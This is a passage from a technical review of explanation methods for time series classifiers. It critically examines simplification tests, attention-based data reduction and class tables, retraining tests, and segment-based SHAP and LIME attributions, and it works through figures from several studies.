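A preserved label shows that the simplified curve contains enough for the classifier to reach the same decision, but not which segment was responsible. None of the four algorithms uses the classifier when choosing points, so at a given setting each produces the same simplification for every classifier. In the heartbeat example at the start, model A responds to the first peak and model C to the later dip. A simplification that keeps both features could be perfectly loyal to both models, and a reader could not tell from it that they work differently.

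The classifier may also give a simplified series the same label as the original for a different reason. If it labelled every straight line "normal", one-segment simplifications of ECG200 would have a loyalty of about two thirds, assuming it labels the original series in roughly the same proportions as the true classes. A loyalty of 85% suggests that the first and last values of a heartbeat carry some information about its class. But the classifier may not have relied on those two values when its input was the whole heartbeat, with its peaks and dips.

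As in the deletion test, the classifier receives unfamiliar inputs, here because the straight lines of a simplified series lack the small fluctuations of real measurements. The label may therefore change even if the dropped points were irrelevant. It may also stay the same by chance, if the classifier tends to assign unfamiliar curves to the class the series already had. Kappa detects this when it happens across a whole dataset, but it cannot identify which series are affected. Loyalty also doesn't measure changes in probability that leave the label the same.

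A loyal simplification may still look quite different from the original to a person. *How to Simplify a Line Chart* (2026) grades 19 algorithms on 80 datasets by how well they preserve visual features such as trends, extremes and roughness. RDP received mostly grades from D to F. Smoothing filters received mostly A's, but they do not reduce the number of points. Marti-Perez and colleagues tested simplified curves only on a language model, GPT-4.1, and not on people.

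### Adding robustness

A label that changes as soon as one of the kept points moves slightly is weak support for a simplification. Telle, Ferri and Håvardstun (2024), in *Optimal Robust Simplifications for Explaining Time Series Classifications*, therefore include the classifier in the choice of points. They consider only simplifications that keep the original label, and among these they look for the lowest value of

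α · error + β · segments + γ · fragility.

The error is the squared distance between the simplified curve and the original series. Fragility is the share of 10,000 randomly altered copies of the simplified curve that get the opposite label. In each copy, every corner and end point is moved up or down at random by up to 10% of the range of values in the dataset, and the lines are redrawn.

Dynamic programming cannot minimise this sum directly, because the classifier can only assess a whole series. Telle and colleagues first use dynamic programming to list the q simplifications with the lowest totals for error and number of segments alone. They then run the classifier on each candidate and add the fragility term. Since fragility is at most 1, this term adds at most γ. If the last candidate's total is at least γ higher than the lowest total among candidates that keep the label, no simplification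 outside the list can be better.

They tried the method on convolutional networks for three UCR datasets. One of these, Chinatown, contains hourly counts of pedestrians at a street corner in Melbourne, and the task is to tell weekdays from weekends. For one prototype, giving more weight to robustness changed the first of six segments from slightly falling to slightly rising, although the new line fitted the data less well. This suggests that the network responds to the slope in the first few hours. This change is better evidence about the network than loyalty alone, because the network's responses caused it.

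Telle and colleagues then used six simplified prototypes to guess a rule that depends only on how far the count falls over the first five hours. They compared the rule's labels with the network's labels and the true labels for all 363 series.

| | Same as the network | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Network | | 96.4% |
| Rule with a cut-off of 250 | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Rule with a cut-off of 325 | 99.7% | 96.7% |

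The first version of the rule is more accurate than the network but has lower fidelity than the second version, so a tester using accuracy alone would have picked the worse description of the network. Telle and colleagues found the second cut-off after checking the first on these same series, so its 99.7% may be slightly optimistic. Even with fidelity that high, the network could be using another feature that correlates with the early fall.

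On ItalyPowerDemand, which separates winter from summer electricity use, a rule about two daily peaks matched 91% of the network's labels. On ECG200 the robustness term had almost no effect, and raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 only moved one corner from instant 40 to instant 39. By a rough estimate, there are over a million ways to choose six of the 96 points that give nearly the same five segments, enough to fill the list of a million candidates. The costs of the first and last candidates differed by only 0.00746, less than either value of γ, so the method had no real alternatives. Telle and colleagues suggest discarding near-duplicates during the search.

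The robustness test does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the shifted curves also consist of straight lines. *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI in Industry* (Røkholt, 2026) applied the method to a classifier for which such lines are clearly not neutral. The classifier labels an electric car's charging session abnormal if a network's forecasts of the charging power over the next few minutes are too far off. A smooth line should be easier to forecast than an irregular one, so simplifying an abnormal session could make it appear normal. In eight examples that Røkholt prints, the normal sessions have one to three segments and the abnormal ones four to twelve, as expected if irregularity itself affects the label.

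The classifier also ignores forecast errors in the first minutes of a session. Røkholt changed the algorithm so that it would not place unnecessary corners there, since a reader might think they had influenced the label. Røkholt could do this because the scoring rule was Røkholt's own design, and it was known which minutes the rule left out. For most trained networks nobody has that information, so a corner in the simplified curve may mark a feature that the classifier ignores.

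## Retrained and surrogate models built from attention

Unlike a loyalty test, a retraining test uses a new model instead of the original classifier. The tester reduces every series in a dataset, trains a model on the reduced series and measures its accuracy against the true labels. If accuracy stays high, the reduced series still contain enough information for the task.

In their 2023 study of transformers, Schwenke and Atzmueller ran such tests on 37 UCR datasets, using attention to choose which points to remove. They also used attention to build a readable table for each class. These tables can classify series on their own or serve as a surrogate for the transformer.

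### The pipeline and its settings

The pipeline turns each measurement into one of three or five SAX symbols, without averaging over windows. It then maps the symbols to evenly spaced numbers, such as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and trains a small transformer to classify the resulting series. The transformer has either two layers with 8 or 16 attention heads each, or five layers with 6 heads each. These three architectures and two symbol counts give six settings per dataset.

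Schwenke and Atzmueller merge the transformer's attention matrices for each series into one, first across heads and then across layers. At each step, they take the sum or the maximum of corresponding entries. With the maximum, a single head can give a position a high value, while the sum also reflects moderate attention from many heads.

A run consisted of one dataset with one setting, repeated on five splits of the data. Each run involved 1,140 models, including the retrained models and tables. After leaving out long series and runs that took more than a day, Schwenke and Atzmueller had 170 runs.

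Many of the transformers performed poorly. The average accuracy across all of them was 0.64 on the original measurements and 0.63 on the symbols, compared with about 0.80 for a shapelet classifier, which fed shapelets into a forest of 100 decision trees. Schwenke and Atzmueller used the same few settings throughout, and they point out that neural networks usually need tuning for each dataset. Only 38 runs had an accuracy above 75% on the symbols, and most of the results below come from those runs. The same dataset can appear up to six times among them.

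More runs passed the 75% mark with five symbols (25 of 83) than with three (13 of 87). Doubling the heads from 8 to 16 hardly changed the accuracy. Transformers with five layers were slightly less accurate than those with two, but fewer of their runs finished in time, so the averages cover different datasets. Schwenke and Atzmueller had also done more tuning on the setting with five symbols, two layers and 8 heads, which had the highest accuracy on the symbols.

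### Similar accuracy, different labels

To compare two models, Schwenke and Atzmueller calculate fidelity as

F = (1/|D|) Σ eq(M(X), I(X)).

D is a set of series, M is the original model, and I is the surrogate or retrained model. The function eq is 1 if both models give series X the same label and 0 otherwise.

The transformers trained on measurements and on symbols had almost the same average accuracy, but they agreed on only 66% of the test series. With a combined error rate of 73%, they could have disagreed even more often. In the 38 better runs, they agreed on 79% of the test series with five symbols and 72% with three.

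The symbols may not be the only cause of the disagreement, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights also disagree on some series. The study did not directly measure how many, but its retraining tests provide a rough estimate. In the 38 runs, one setting removed only 6% of the points, yet the retrained model labelled 12% of the test series differently from the model trained on the full symbol series. Ordinary variation between training runs may therefore account for roughly half of the disagreement in the better runs.

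Some of the rest may arise because the models use different features. *Unveiling Signal Property Usage in Transformers for Time Series Classification* reports that the signal properties a transformer responds to depend on the dataset, the batch size and the preprocessing. For example, replacing a series with its rate of change made transformers more sensitive to frequency and sharp transitions, but slightly less sensitive to amplitude. SAX is also preprocessing, and it replaces gradual changes with jumps.

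### Removing weakly attended points

The retraining branch of the study is called Local Attention-based Symbolic Abstraction (LASA). It reduces the merged attention matrix for a series to one score per time point, again using either the sum or the maximum. The printed formula sums each row, but every row of an attention matrix adds up to one, so using sums at every step would give all points the same score. Schwenke and Atzmueller presumably summed the columns instead, which gives the total attention each point receives.

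LASA then applies two thresholds. It keeps points that score above the high threshold and drops points below the low one. It replaces each run of neighbouring points between the thresholds with a single point in the middle of the run, set to the run's median value. It fills the gaps with straight lines, except for gaps at the start or end of the series, which get a mask value. The table applies this to the earlier invented series, using made-up attention scores with an average of 1 and thresholds of 1 and 0.83. For readability, it uses the measurements instead of symbols.

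| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Treatment | merge | merge | merge | keep | keep | keep | drop | drop |
| New series | mask | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | mask | mask |

Four of the eight points remain, so the data reduction is 50%. The next table gives average results for the 38 better runs. "Sum" and "maximum" refer to all three merging steps. Accuracy changes (in percentage points) and fidelity are both relative to the transformer trained on the full symbol series.

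| Merging | High threshold | Low threshold | Points removed | Change in accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.56 × largest score | none | 6% | −2 | 88% |
| Sum | 0.50 × largest score | 0.33 × largest score | 4% | −4 | 87% |
| Sum | average | 0.83 × average | 48% | −7 | 82% |
| Maximum | average | 0.83 × average | 56% | −11 | 77% |
| Maximum | 0.50 × largest score | 0.33 × largest score | 58% | −17 | 72% |
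| Maximum | 1.25 × average | 0.67 × average | 70% | −10 | 77% |
| Sum | 1.25 × average | 0.67 × average | 92% | −27 | 62% |

The loss of accuracy depends on more than the number of points removed. Removing 70% under one rule reduced accuracy less than removing 58% under another. The standard deviations of the accuracy changes range from 6 to 17 percentage points, so results varied widely between runs. Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that a person needs to adjust the thresholds for each dataset.

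In their discussion, they emphasise a more favourable result, that removing over 96% of the points reduced accuracy by an average of about 13 percentage points. That average covers all 170 runs, including many in which the transformer had learned little and so had little accuracy to lose. In the better runs, the same setting reduced accuracy by 27 percentage points.

The results for sums suggest that total attention was spread almost evenly over the series. With a high threshold of half the largest score, only 4% of the points disappeared, so nearly all points must have received a substantial share of the maximum. With thresholds of 1.25 and 0.67 times the average, most points would fall between the two, and LASA would merge long runs of them. If every point fell between the thresholds, the whole series would shrink to one point with the median value. So the removal of 92% of the points does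 not mean that attention marked 92% of them as unimportant.

Nearly uniform attention scores also weaken the most favourable result, the loss of only 7 points after removing 48% of the data points. If most scores are close to the average, a threshold at the average separates data points that received almost the same attention. Removing a random half might have worked equally well. Schwenke and Atzmueller list the models they trained in each run, and no model used randomly thinned series, so they cannot rule this out.

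### What a retrained model can show

Retraining after removal is called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) explain in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* that its inventors wanted to avoid giving a trained network unfamiliar inputs, as a deletion test does.

However, the result describes the new model and the data, not the original classifier. In the earlier heartbeat example, model A used only the first peak, but a new model trained without that peak could learn to use the accompanying dip and be just as accurate. A tester might wrongly conclude that the peak was unimportant to A. Low accuracy after retraining is also ambiguous, since the new model may have trained badly.

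Whether the reduced data appears to keep enough information also depends on the type of model trained on it. In the 38 better runs, shapelet classifiers trained on the full symbol series were about 4 percentage points less accurate than the transformers. On the series with 48% of the points removed, they were 24 points less accurate, while the retrained transformers lost 7. Schwenke and Atzmueller could not fully explain the drop. They suggest that the information was still there but in a form that shapelets could not use, or that the search for shapelets had too little time.

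Fidelity after retraining is no better as evidence. The retrained transformers agreed with the original symbol transformers 82% of the time, slightly more often than the shapelet classifiers did (about 78%), and their fidelity differed less between training and test series. Schwenke and Atzmueller infer that the retrained models share some "core decision elements" with the original. But networks with the same architecture and similar training data would probably agree more often than a network and a forest of decision trees, regardless of which points were kept.

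A retrained model can also use information that the remaining values do not contain. Suppose a label is true only if two switches are both on. A correct attribution must mark both switches to explain a "true" label, but only needs to mark one switch that is off to explain a "false" label. If the tester hides all unmarked switches, "true" cases have two visible switches and "false" cases have one. A new model can then get every label right by counting the visible switches, without using their positions.

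*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* measures this leak on 21 small datasets whose labels follow from AND, OR and XOR rules. Each dataset contains inputs that never affect the label. Schwenke and Atzmueller generated every combination of inputs and applied 14 attribution methods, including attention. They then masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, and retrained the network. Altogether they trained about 405,000 networks.

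Because the rules are known, Schwenke and Atzmueller could calculate the share of labels that follow from the visible inputs alone. Among networks that originally reached 100% accuracy, accuracy after retraining differed from this share by an average of 22 to 54 percentage points, depending on the attribution method (29 for attention). Good guesses about the masked inputs could explain some of the difference, but 4 to 21 points remained after allowing for the best statistical guesses (13 for attention). They conclude that the retrained networks obtained class information from the masks themselves.

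LASA can leak class information in the same way. The original transformer's attention determines which points are kept in each series, so the selection may depend on the class the transformer has recognised. Replacing the removed points with straight lines makes them less obvious than masking would, but the corners still show where some of the kept points were, and the mask values remain at both ends. Part of the accuracy after retraining may therefore come from which points were kept rather than from their values.

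A retraining test also does not show whether all the kept points were necessary. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) addresses this with TimePNS, which explains a trained transformer and tries to remove parts of the series that are predictive but unnecessary. The experiments use planted patterns as ground truth on three synthetic datasets and a deletion test on three real ones, so they keep the original classifier instead of training a new one.

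### Class tables

The 2023 study's other approach is the Global Coherence Representation (GCR), which summarises the attention for all training series in a table for each class. In the full form, each entry corresponds to two symbols and two positions. For example, one entry in the class A table holds the attention from a "high" at step 10 to a "low" at step 40. GCR adds each attention value from the class A training series to the matching entry. Smaller forms combine entries. For five symbols and 100 steps, the sizes are as follows.

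| Form | Entries for | Numbers per class |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Each pair of symbols at each pair of steps | 5 × 5 × 100 × 100 = 250,000 |
| Intermediate | Each attended symbol at each pair of steps | 5 × 100 × 100 = 50,000 |
| Compact | Each symbol at each step | 5 × 100 = 500 |

A reader can view the compact form as a picture with five rows, where bright cells mark the symbols typical of each step. The full form has 25 pictures, each 100 by 100 cells.

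To classify a new series with the compact form, the program looks up the entry for each of its symbols, adds them up and divides by the highest total possible for that class:

S(c) = Σᵢ P(xᵢ, i, c) / Σᵢ maxᵥ P(v, i, c).

Here P(v, i, c) is the entry for symbol v at step i in the table for class c, and xᵢ is the new series' symbol at step i. The predicted class is the one with the highest S. The table below shows made-up entries for two classes of three-step series.

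| Symbol | Rising: step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Falling: step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Low | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Both classes have a maximum total of 15. The series "low, high, high" scores (6 + 1 + 5)/15 = 0.80 for "rising" and (0 + 1 + 0)/15 = 0.07 for "falling". Anyone can check the calculation, so the table is a faithful explanation of its own labels, but this doesn't show that it also explains the transformer.

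In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller justify using such tables to evaluate attributions by arguing that, if the scores measure importance, some simple method should be able to classify inputs with them as weights. A table can also leave out an input entirely, which a neural network cannot do.

A table built from sums also reflects how often each symbol occurs at each step. If every point received the same attention, the compact table would only count these occurrences, and such counts can often separate classes. To reduce this effect, Schwenke and Atzmueller also built tables from average attention, dividing each entry by the number of values added to it. In the 38 better runs, full tables built from sums were about 5 percentage points less accurate than the transformers, and those built from averages were about 14 points less accurate. This suggests that much of the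 tables' accuracy comes from symbol frequencies, although averages are also less reliable when an entry rests on only a few unusual series.

### Tables as surrogates

A table fitted to the true labels is a separate classifier. To make it a surrogate for the symbol transformer, Schwenke and Atzmueller replaced the true labels of the training series with the transformer's predictions. They did the same for the shapelet classifiers. In the better runs, training on the predicted labels raised the fidelity of the tables on test series from 0.79 to 0.86. The next table compares these table surrogates with the best of the shapelet surrogates.

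| | Training series, all runs | Test series, all runs | Training series, 38 runs | Test series, 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class tables | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Shapelets | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The tables lead the shapelet surrogates by six percentage points over all runs but by only about one in the better runs. Failed shapelet surrogates may explain part of the six-point lead. Over all runs, the shapelet surrogates' fidelity on training series had a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Fidelity cannot exceed 1, so a spread this large means that a few runs scored near zero and almost all the others near one. If one run in twenty also scored zero on the test series, the remaining runs averaged about 0.84, close to the tables' 0.86.

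A table's label is more reliable when the winning class has a higher score. With the best table chosen for each run, the tables agreed with the symbol transformer on about 88% of all test series, 94% of the half with the highest scores, and 98% of the top tenth. A reader could therefore rely on the tables for typical members of a class and treat them with caution elsewhere.

All these figures concern the transformer trained on symbols, which agreed with the transformer trained on the original measurements on only 66% of test series. Because the tables have a fidelity of 0.86 to the symbol-trained transformer, they might match the original one on as few as 52% of series. The actual figure is probably higher, but it would have to be measured separately.

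Tables with high fidelity were also harder to read. When Schwenke and Atzmueller fitted tables to the true labels, the full form was the most accurate in 32 of the 38 better runs with sum merging. The best compact tables were about 10 percentage points less accurate than the transformers, twice the loss of the best full tables. The 500-cell picture is therefore easy to read but often isn't the version that performed well.

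### Choosing the best of many tables

Each run produced 160 tables, which differed in their form, in how attention was merged and in whether two optional changes were applied. One change subtracts each class's attention from the tables of the other classes, to emphasise what is distinctive about each class. The other leaves out low attention values. After the first comparison, Schwenke and Atzmueller mostly report the best table for each run. The accuracies below are for tables fitted to the true labels in the 38 better runs. They are relative to the symbol transformers and averaged over the four ways of merging attention.

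| Tables to choose from | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full form with sums in every run | −4.6 points |
| Best of the eight basic tables in each run | −2.6 points |
| Also with penalties for other classes | −0.3 points |
| Also without low attention values | +0.2 points |

The tables thus appear to match the transformers once there are enough tables to choose from. Schwenke and Atzmueller describe the selection as "per test instance" in one place and per dataset in another. The counts of winning tables add up to 170, so the selection was probably made once per run. They mention no separate validation data, which suggests that they chose the tables by their results on the test series.

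Choosing in this way favours tables that were lucky on the test series. For example, suppose 24 tables each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 100 series. Each measured accuracy would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the measurement errors were independent, the best of the 24 would on average appear about 8 points too accurate. Real tables for the same dataset misclassify many of the same series, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still account for much of the 4.8-point gain. The gain may also arise because different datasets need different tables, as Schwenke and Atzmueller believe. Choosing the table on validation data and then measuring its accuracy once on the test series would separate these explanations.

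The fidelity of 0.86 also comes from choosing the best basic table in each run, while the shapelet surrogate used one setting throughout. The lead is only about one percentage point in the better runs, so this selection could explain all of it.

### A task the tables cannot represent

Schwenke and Atzmueller built a simple task to expose the limits of the tables. Each series has ten values, each zero or one, and its label is the number of ones. The transformer was over 98% accurate, but the tables reached only 31%. When the training set contained all 1,024 possible series, the tables' accuracy fell to 25%.

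In a calculation with equal attention, the compact form labels almost every series "five", which explains the result. In that class, zeros and ones are equally common at every step, so both symbols have the same entry in the table and every series reaches the highest possible total. In any other class, one symbol is more common, so a series that mixes the two gets a lower total. The label "five" is correct for 252 of the 1,024 series, or 25%, which matches the accuracy in the study.

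The tables did better, with an accuracy of up to 89%, when the task was only to decide whether a series contained more than four ones. Counting is hard for them because they record which symbols occur at which steps, while the count does not depend on position. Schwenke and Atzmueller expect similar difficulties when the label depends on frequency. A pattern that can appear anywhere in the series, such as an irregular beat in a long heart recording, would probably be difficult too.

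### Attention as evidence of importance

The 2023 study tested whether two equally good transformers have similar attention for the same series, as they should if attention shows what matters in it. The study measured the distance between merged attention matrices. In the 38 better runs with sum merging, the average distance was 3.9 for the same series in two transformers trained on different splits of the data. Within one transformer, it was 3.7 for two series of the same class and 4.3 for series of different classes. Retraining thus changed the attention for a series about as much as replacing the series with another of the same class. Attention seems to retain some information about the class but is not a stable ranking of individual points.

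The datasets with logical rules allow a more direct test because the inputs needed for each label are known. For 48% of inputs, averaged over the classes, attention scored at least one necessary input below an irrelevant one, the fourth-worst result of the 14 methods. Integrated Gradients had the best result, at 26%. But when Schwenke and Atzmueller built full tables from the scores, attention had the highest fidelity, at 76%, compared with 63% for Integrated Gradients. These tables used averages instead of sums, so symbol frequencies alone cannot explain the result.

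Attention can therefore help predict a network's labels even when it wrongly indicates which inputs matter in a particular case. The rules are much simpler than real data, and their inputs are independent, unlike neighbouring measurements in a time series. But independence should make the necessary inputs easier to identify, so the errors are a reason for caution about inferring importance from attention in harder cases.

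*A Global Dataset-Specific Any-Order Minimal Expectation Baseline for Saliency Scores* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) provides a reference point that the same researchers' 2023 study lacked. It uses a version of the class table called SimpleGCR to set a minimum performance that attribution scores should reach on each dataset. The researchers tested current attribution methods against this minimum on univariate datasets from the UCR and UEA archives and judged the methods sub-optimal.

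## Comparisons of points, segments and learned symbols

Scoring each quarter of a 96-point heartbeat, instead of each point, reduces the number of scores from 96 to four. Some researchers keep the classifier and use larger units only in the explanation. Others train a new classifier on segments or symbols and explain that one instead. If the new classifier's explanations do better on a test, this may be because of the units or because the new classifier is easier to explain.

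### Segments as players

SHAP bases its scores on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. The players are parts of the input, and the earnings are the change in the classifier's output. SHAP leaves a part out by replacing its values with background values, such as zeros or the average training series. The part's score is its average effect on the output over all orders in which the parts could be added. A part can be a single point, but *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) also defines parts by frequency and by summary statistics of the series.

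Suppose a 30-point series consists of segment A, with 25 points, and segment B, with 5. The table shows made-up probabilities for "infarction".

| Segments with their original values | Neither | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If A joins first, it adds 0.40 and B then adds 0.30. If B joins first, it adds 0.10 and A then adds 0.60. A's score is therefore (0.40 + 0.60)/2 = 0.50, and B's is (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20. The two scores sum to 0.70, the full difference between 0.10 and 0.80.

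Segments also make SHAP values feasible to calculate. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of 96 points, but only 16 combinations of four segments. SHAP remains slow even when programs sample the combinations instead of trying them all. On one dataset, Serramazza and colleagues needed 24 hours for SHAP and 15 minutes for dCAM, a method designed for multivariate series. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* that segments reduce the running time by a few orders of magnitude.

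LIME can also score segments, by fitting its linear model to versions of the series with random sets of segments switched off. If a series has very few segments, the model has few distinct versions to fit. *InteDisUX* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined LIMESegment, a version of LIME that cuts a series where its pattern changes. In its experiments, LIMESegment always produced three segments, which allow only eight combinations, so many of its 100 altered series were duplicates. The paper also reports a series in the Chinatown pedestrian data for which the classifier put all of LIME's altered versions in one class, which gives every segment a score of zero.

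### One score for 25 points

The explanation in the example has two scores, but the usual deletion test requires ranking all 30 points. The simplest solution is to copy each segment's score to all its points. The scores in A then add up to 25 × 0.50 = 12.5, although A scored 0.50. Papadeas and colleagues propose dividing the score by the segment's length, so that each point in A gets 0.02 and the total stays at 0.50.

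The two rules produce different deletion orders. The table assumes that the tester uses SHAP's background values as replacements, and that the probability changes evenly as the tester replaces the values in a segment.

| Rule | Score per point in A | Score per point in B | Deleted first | Drop after 5 points | Mean drop over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.50 | 0.20 | A | 0.12 | 0.37 |
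| Divide by length | 0.02 | 0.04 | B | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The classifier and the two segment scores are the same in both rows, yet the explanation in the second row looks more faithful. Dividing by length ranks points by their effect per point, and that ranking does well on a point-by-point deletion curve. A reader who sees the scores of A and B learns the same thing under either rule.

Dividing evenly also assumes that every point in a segment matters equally. If A's whole effect came from a single spike, its 25 points would still have equal scores. A tester who broke the ties at random would need 13 deletions within A, on average, to reach the spike, but would need only one with a point-by-point attribution that found it. The segment explanation would score lower because it lacks this detail, even if it ranked the segments correctly.

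Deleting whole segments avoids the ties, but replacing 25 points alters a series more than replacing 5. A random ranking of single points is then not a suitable baseline, so the tester would have to delete random stretches of the same lengths instead.

### Segment count, boundaries and background

Papadeas and colleagues compared equal-length segments with seven algorithms that choose boundaries from the data. They used four classifiers and five datasets, with series of 150 to 4,767 time steps. For most pairs of dataset and classifier, the scores hardly depended on the segmentation, the SHAP background or the replacement values. Equal-length segments matched or outperformed most of the alternatives, and setting their boundaries takes no computation.

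Most of the algorithms produced segments of similar length, so this is only weak evidence against boundaries that follow the data. The clearest exception was KeplerLightCurves, a dataset of star brightness measurements, where three algorithms produced a mix of very long and very short segments. With a ResNet classifier, these three scored below the others when the test used noise and SHAP used a background of zeros, but above them when the test replaced points with the overall mean.

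The study's main conclusion is that the number of segments matters more than the method of choosing them, but none of the reported comparisons varies only the number of segments. They vary the segmentation method, the background and the replacement values. The conclusion is still plausible, because the number of segments limits how precisely an explanation can locate a pattern.

Dividing scores by segment length improved the results in the vast majority of cases. The gains were largest on KeplerLightCurves and EOG (eye-movement signals), the datasets whose segments varied most in length. With equal-length segments, the division made practically no difference, since dividing every score by almost the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

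Papadeas and colleagues recommend using the training average rather than zeros as the background, but their tests gave conflicting results. One test replaces points with the average series of an opposing class. For MiniRocket, a fast classifier based on convolutions, the average background scored better on this test for both GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, and MilitaryPress, a dataset of exercise recordings. On the deletion test of Turbé and colleagues, zeros scored better for GunPoint, while the better background for MilitaryPress depended on the replacement values. An average series resembles another average series more than it resembles zeros, so the first test may favour the average background for the same reason that IG did best when its baseline matched the test's replacement values.

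### Segments chosen by the measure that scores them

Tran and colleagues use the classifier to choose segment boundaries. Their method, InteDisUX, starts with short, equal segments and scores each by adding up the Integrated Gradients of its points. It then merges neighbouring segments one pair at a time. At each step it picks the merge that makes neighbouring segments most distinct without lowering a faithfulness score, and it stops when every remaining merge would lower that score. It calculates the faithfulness score by reversing the highest-scoring segment in time and measuring how far the classifier's probability for the true label falls.

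The same faithfulness score is also the main test measure. Averaged over five types of network, Tran and colleagues' method, InteDisUX, beat LIMESegment on all 12 UCR datasets, with 0.666 against 0.179 on ECG200. But InteDisUX rejects every merge that would lower this score, and LIMESegment has no such check. Without the check, InteDisUX beat LIMESegment on only eight datasets. A version that kept LIMESegment's segments and replaced only LIME's scores with summed gradients provides better evidence, because it did not use the faithfulness score to choose anything. It beat LIMESegment on 11 of the 12 datasets.

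Searching for a segment that the classifier responds to is a reasonable way to build an explanation, but a search based on reversal may find the segments where reversal produces the strangest curve. Replacing the chosen segment with its mean would be a more independent check. The score also does not adjust for segment length, although reversing a longer segment usually changes more of the series. Because the score is based on the true label, it can misjudge explanations of wrong predictions, as can deletion tests based on accuracy.

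Synthetic data can also favour a particular method. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) explains multivariate models by assigning credit to groups of related channels over stretches of time. Kim and Park tested it on series with 12 channels and 100 steps, in which they had planted patterns of exactly this form. They scored each method by dividing the number of cells that were both highlighted and planted by the number that were either. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.403, and the next best method, SequenceSHAP, averaged 0.324. Kim and Park concede that the design may favour their method. Patterns that cut across channel groups and time segments would be a harder test.

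Segment-based explanations may generally do better when the patterns that distinguish classes are contiguous. *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra et al., 2026) compared LIME with LIMESegment on a univariate dataset whose classes differ in two rising or falling stretches. LIME's AUC-PR was 0.26, barely above the 0.23 of a random ranking, while LIMESegment's was 0.76. The paper's only comparison of the two methods on real data uses FordA. LIME's two scores and standard deviations on FordA are identical to those printed for KernelSHAP on a different dataset, so one set is probably a copying error.

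On real data, Kim and Park spread each player's score evenly over its cells and deleted the same share of cells for every method. GroupSegment-SHAP had the best score on all four datasets. On electrocardiograms, it scored 0.171, compared with 0.066 for KernelSHAP, which assigned scores to single cells. Part of this gap may be estimation error. All methods nominally had the same budget, but on the power-system dataset each extra unit of budget took GroupSegment-SHAP about 15 times as long as KernelSHAP. This suggests that KernelSHAP ran the model far less often, even though it had 672 scores to estimate and GroupSegment-SHAP had only about 24.

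A comparison with equal numbers of players avoids this problem. Kim and Park ran one on the power-system dataset, where the model forecasts a value instead of choosing a class. A higher score is better.

| Players | Boundaries from the data | Equal windows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped channels (about 24 players) | 25.86 | 23.25 |
| Single channels (about 41 players) | 18.15 | 20.79 |

On this dataset, boundaries that followed the data helped when the channels were grouped and hurt when they were not, so neither kind of boundary was always better.

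### Learned codes

Readers shown a highlighted segment must still work out what kind of pattern it contains. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) replaces each 25-step patch with a code from a learned list, so a 500-step recording becomes 20 codes. A network learns the list by compressing series into codes and rebuilding the series from those codes as accurately as possible. Of the two networks tested, VQ-VAE picks the code nearest to its internal summary of a patch, and DVAE learns a probability for each code. A learned code can represent a shape, whereas a SAX letter represents only an average level.

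A new classifier then takes the codes as input, and the attribution method scores each code. In the deletion test, Hahn and colleagues replace the highest-ranked codes with an "unknown" code. For classifiers of raw measurements, they overwrite stretches of the series with a baseline such as zero. They measure accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall and so depends on the true labels. The final score is the area under the F1 curve for random deletion minus the area for deletion in order of attribution, so a score of zero means that the attribution did no better than chance.

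The three datasets contain welding signals, vibrations of a milling machine (CNC), and single heartbeats (ECG). The table compares multilayer perceptrons trained on different inputs. Each entry is the best result among four attribution methods.

| Dataset | Raw measurements | SAX | DVAE codes | VQ-VAE codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNC | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| ECG | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
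| Welding | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Learned codes beat SAX on all three datasets, but raw measurements beat both on two of them. The comparison with raw measurements is uneven because Hahn and colleagues replaced 10% or 15% of the codes with the unknown code during training, and they did not describe similar training for the raw classifiers. This replacement should make a classifier less sensitive to missing codes and so lower its deletion scores.

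The CNC result is the only one that favours codes, and it is also the least informative. About 96% of the series belong to one class, and a classifier that always chose that class would have an average F1 of 0.49. Two of the four raw classifiers had an area of 0.49 under random deletion, and almost no attribution method changed that area. These two classifiers probably gave nearly every series the same label, so there was nothing for the attribution methods to explain.

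Hahn and colleagues conclude that codes make explanations much more compact without a loss of accuracy, but they report neither the size of the explanations nor the accuracy of the classifiers on intact data. The number of scores necessarily falls about 25-fold, but an attribution could still spread its weight over all the codes. A code is only a number, so the reader has to look at the patch behind it to interpret it, and the network that assigns the codes is itself a black box.

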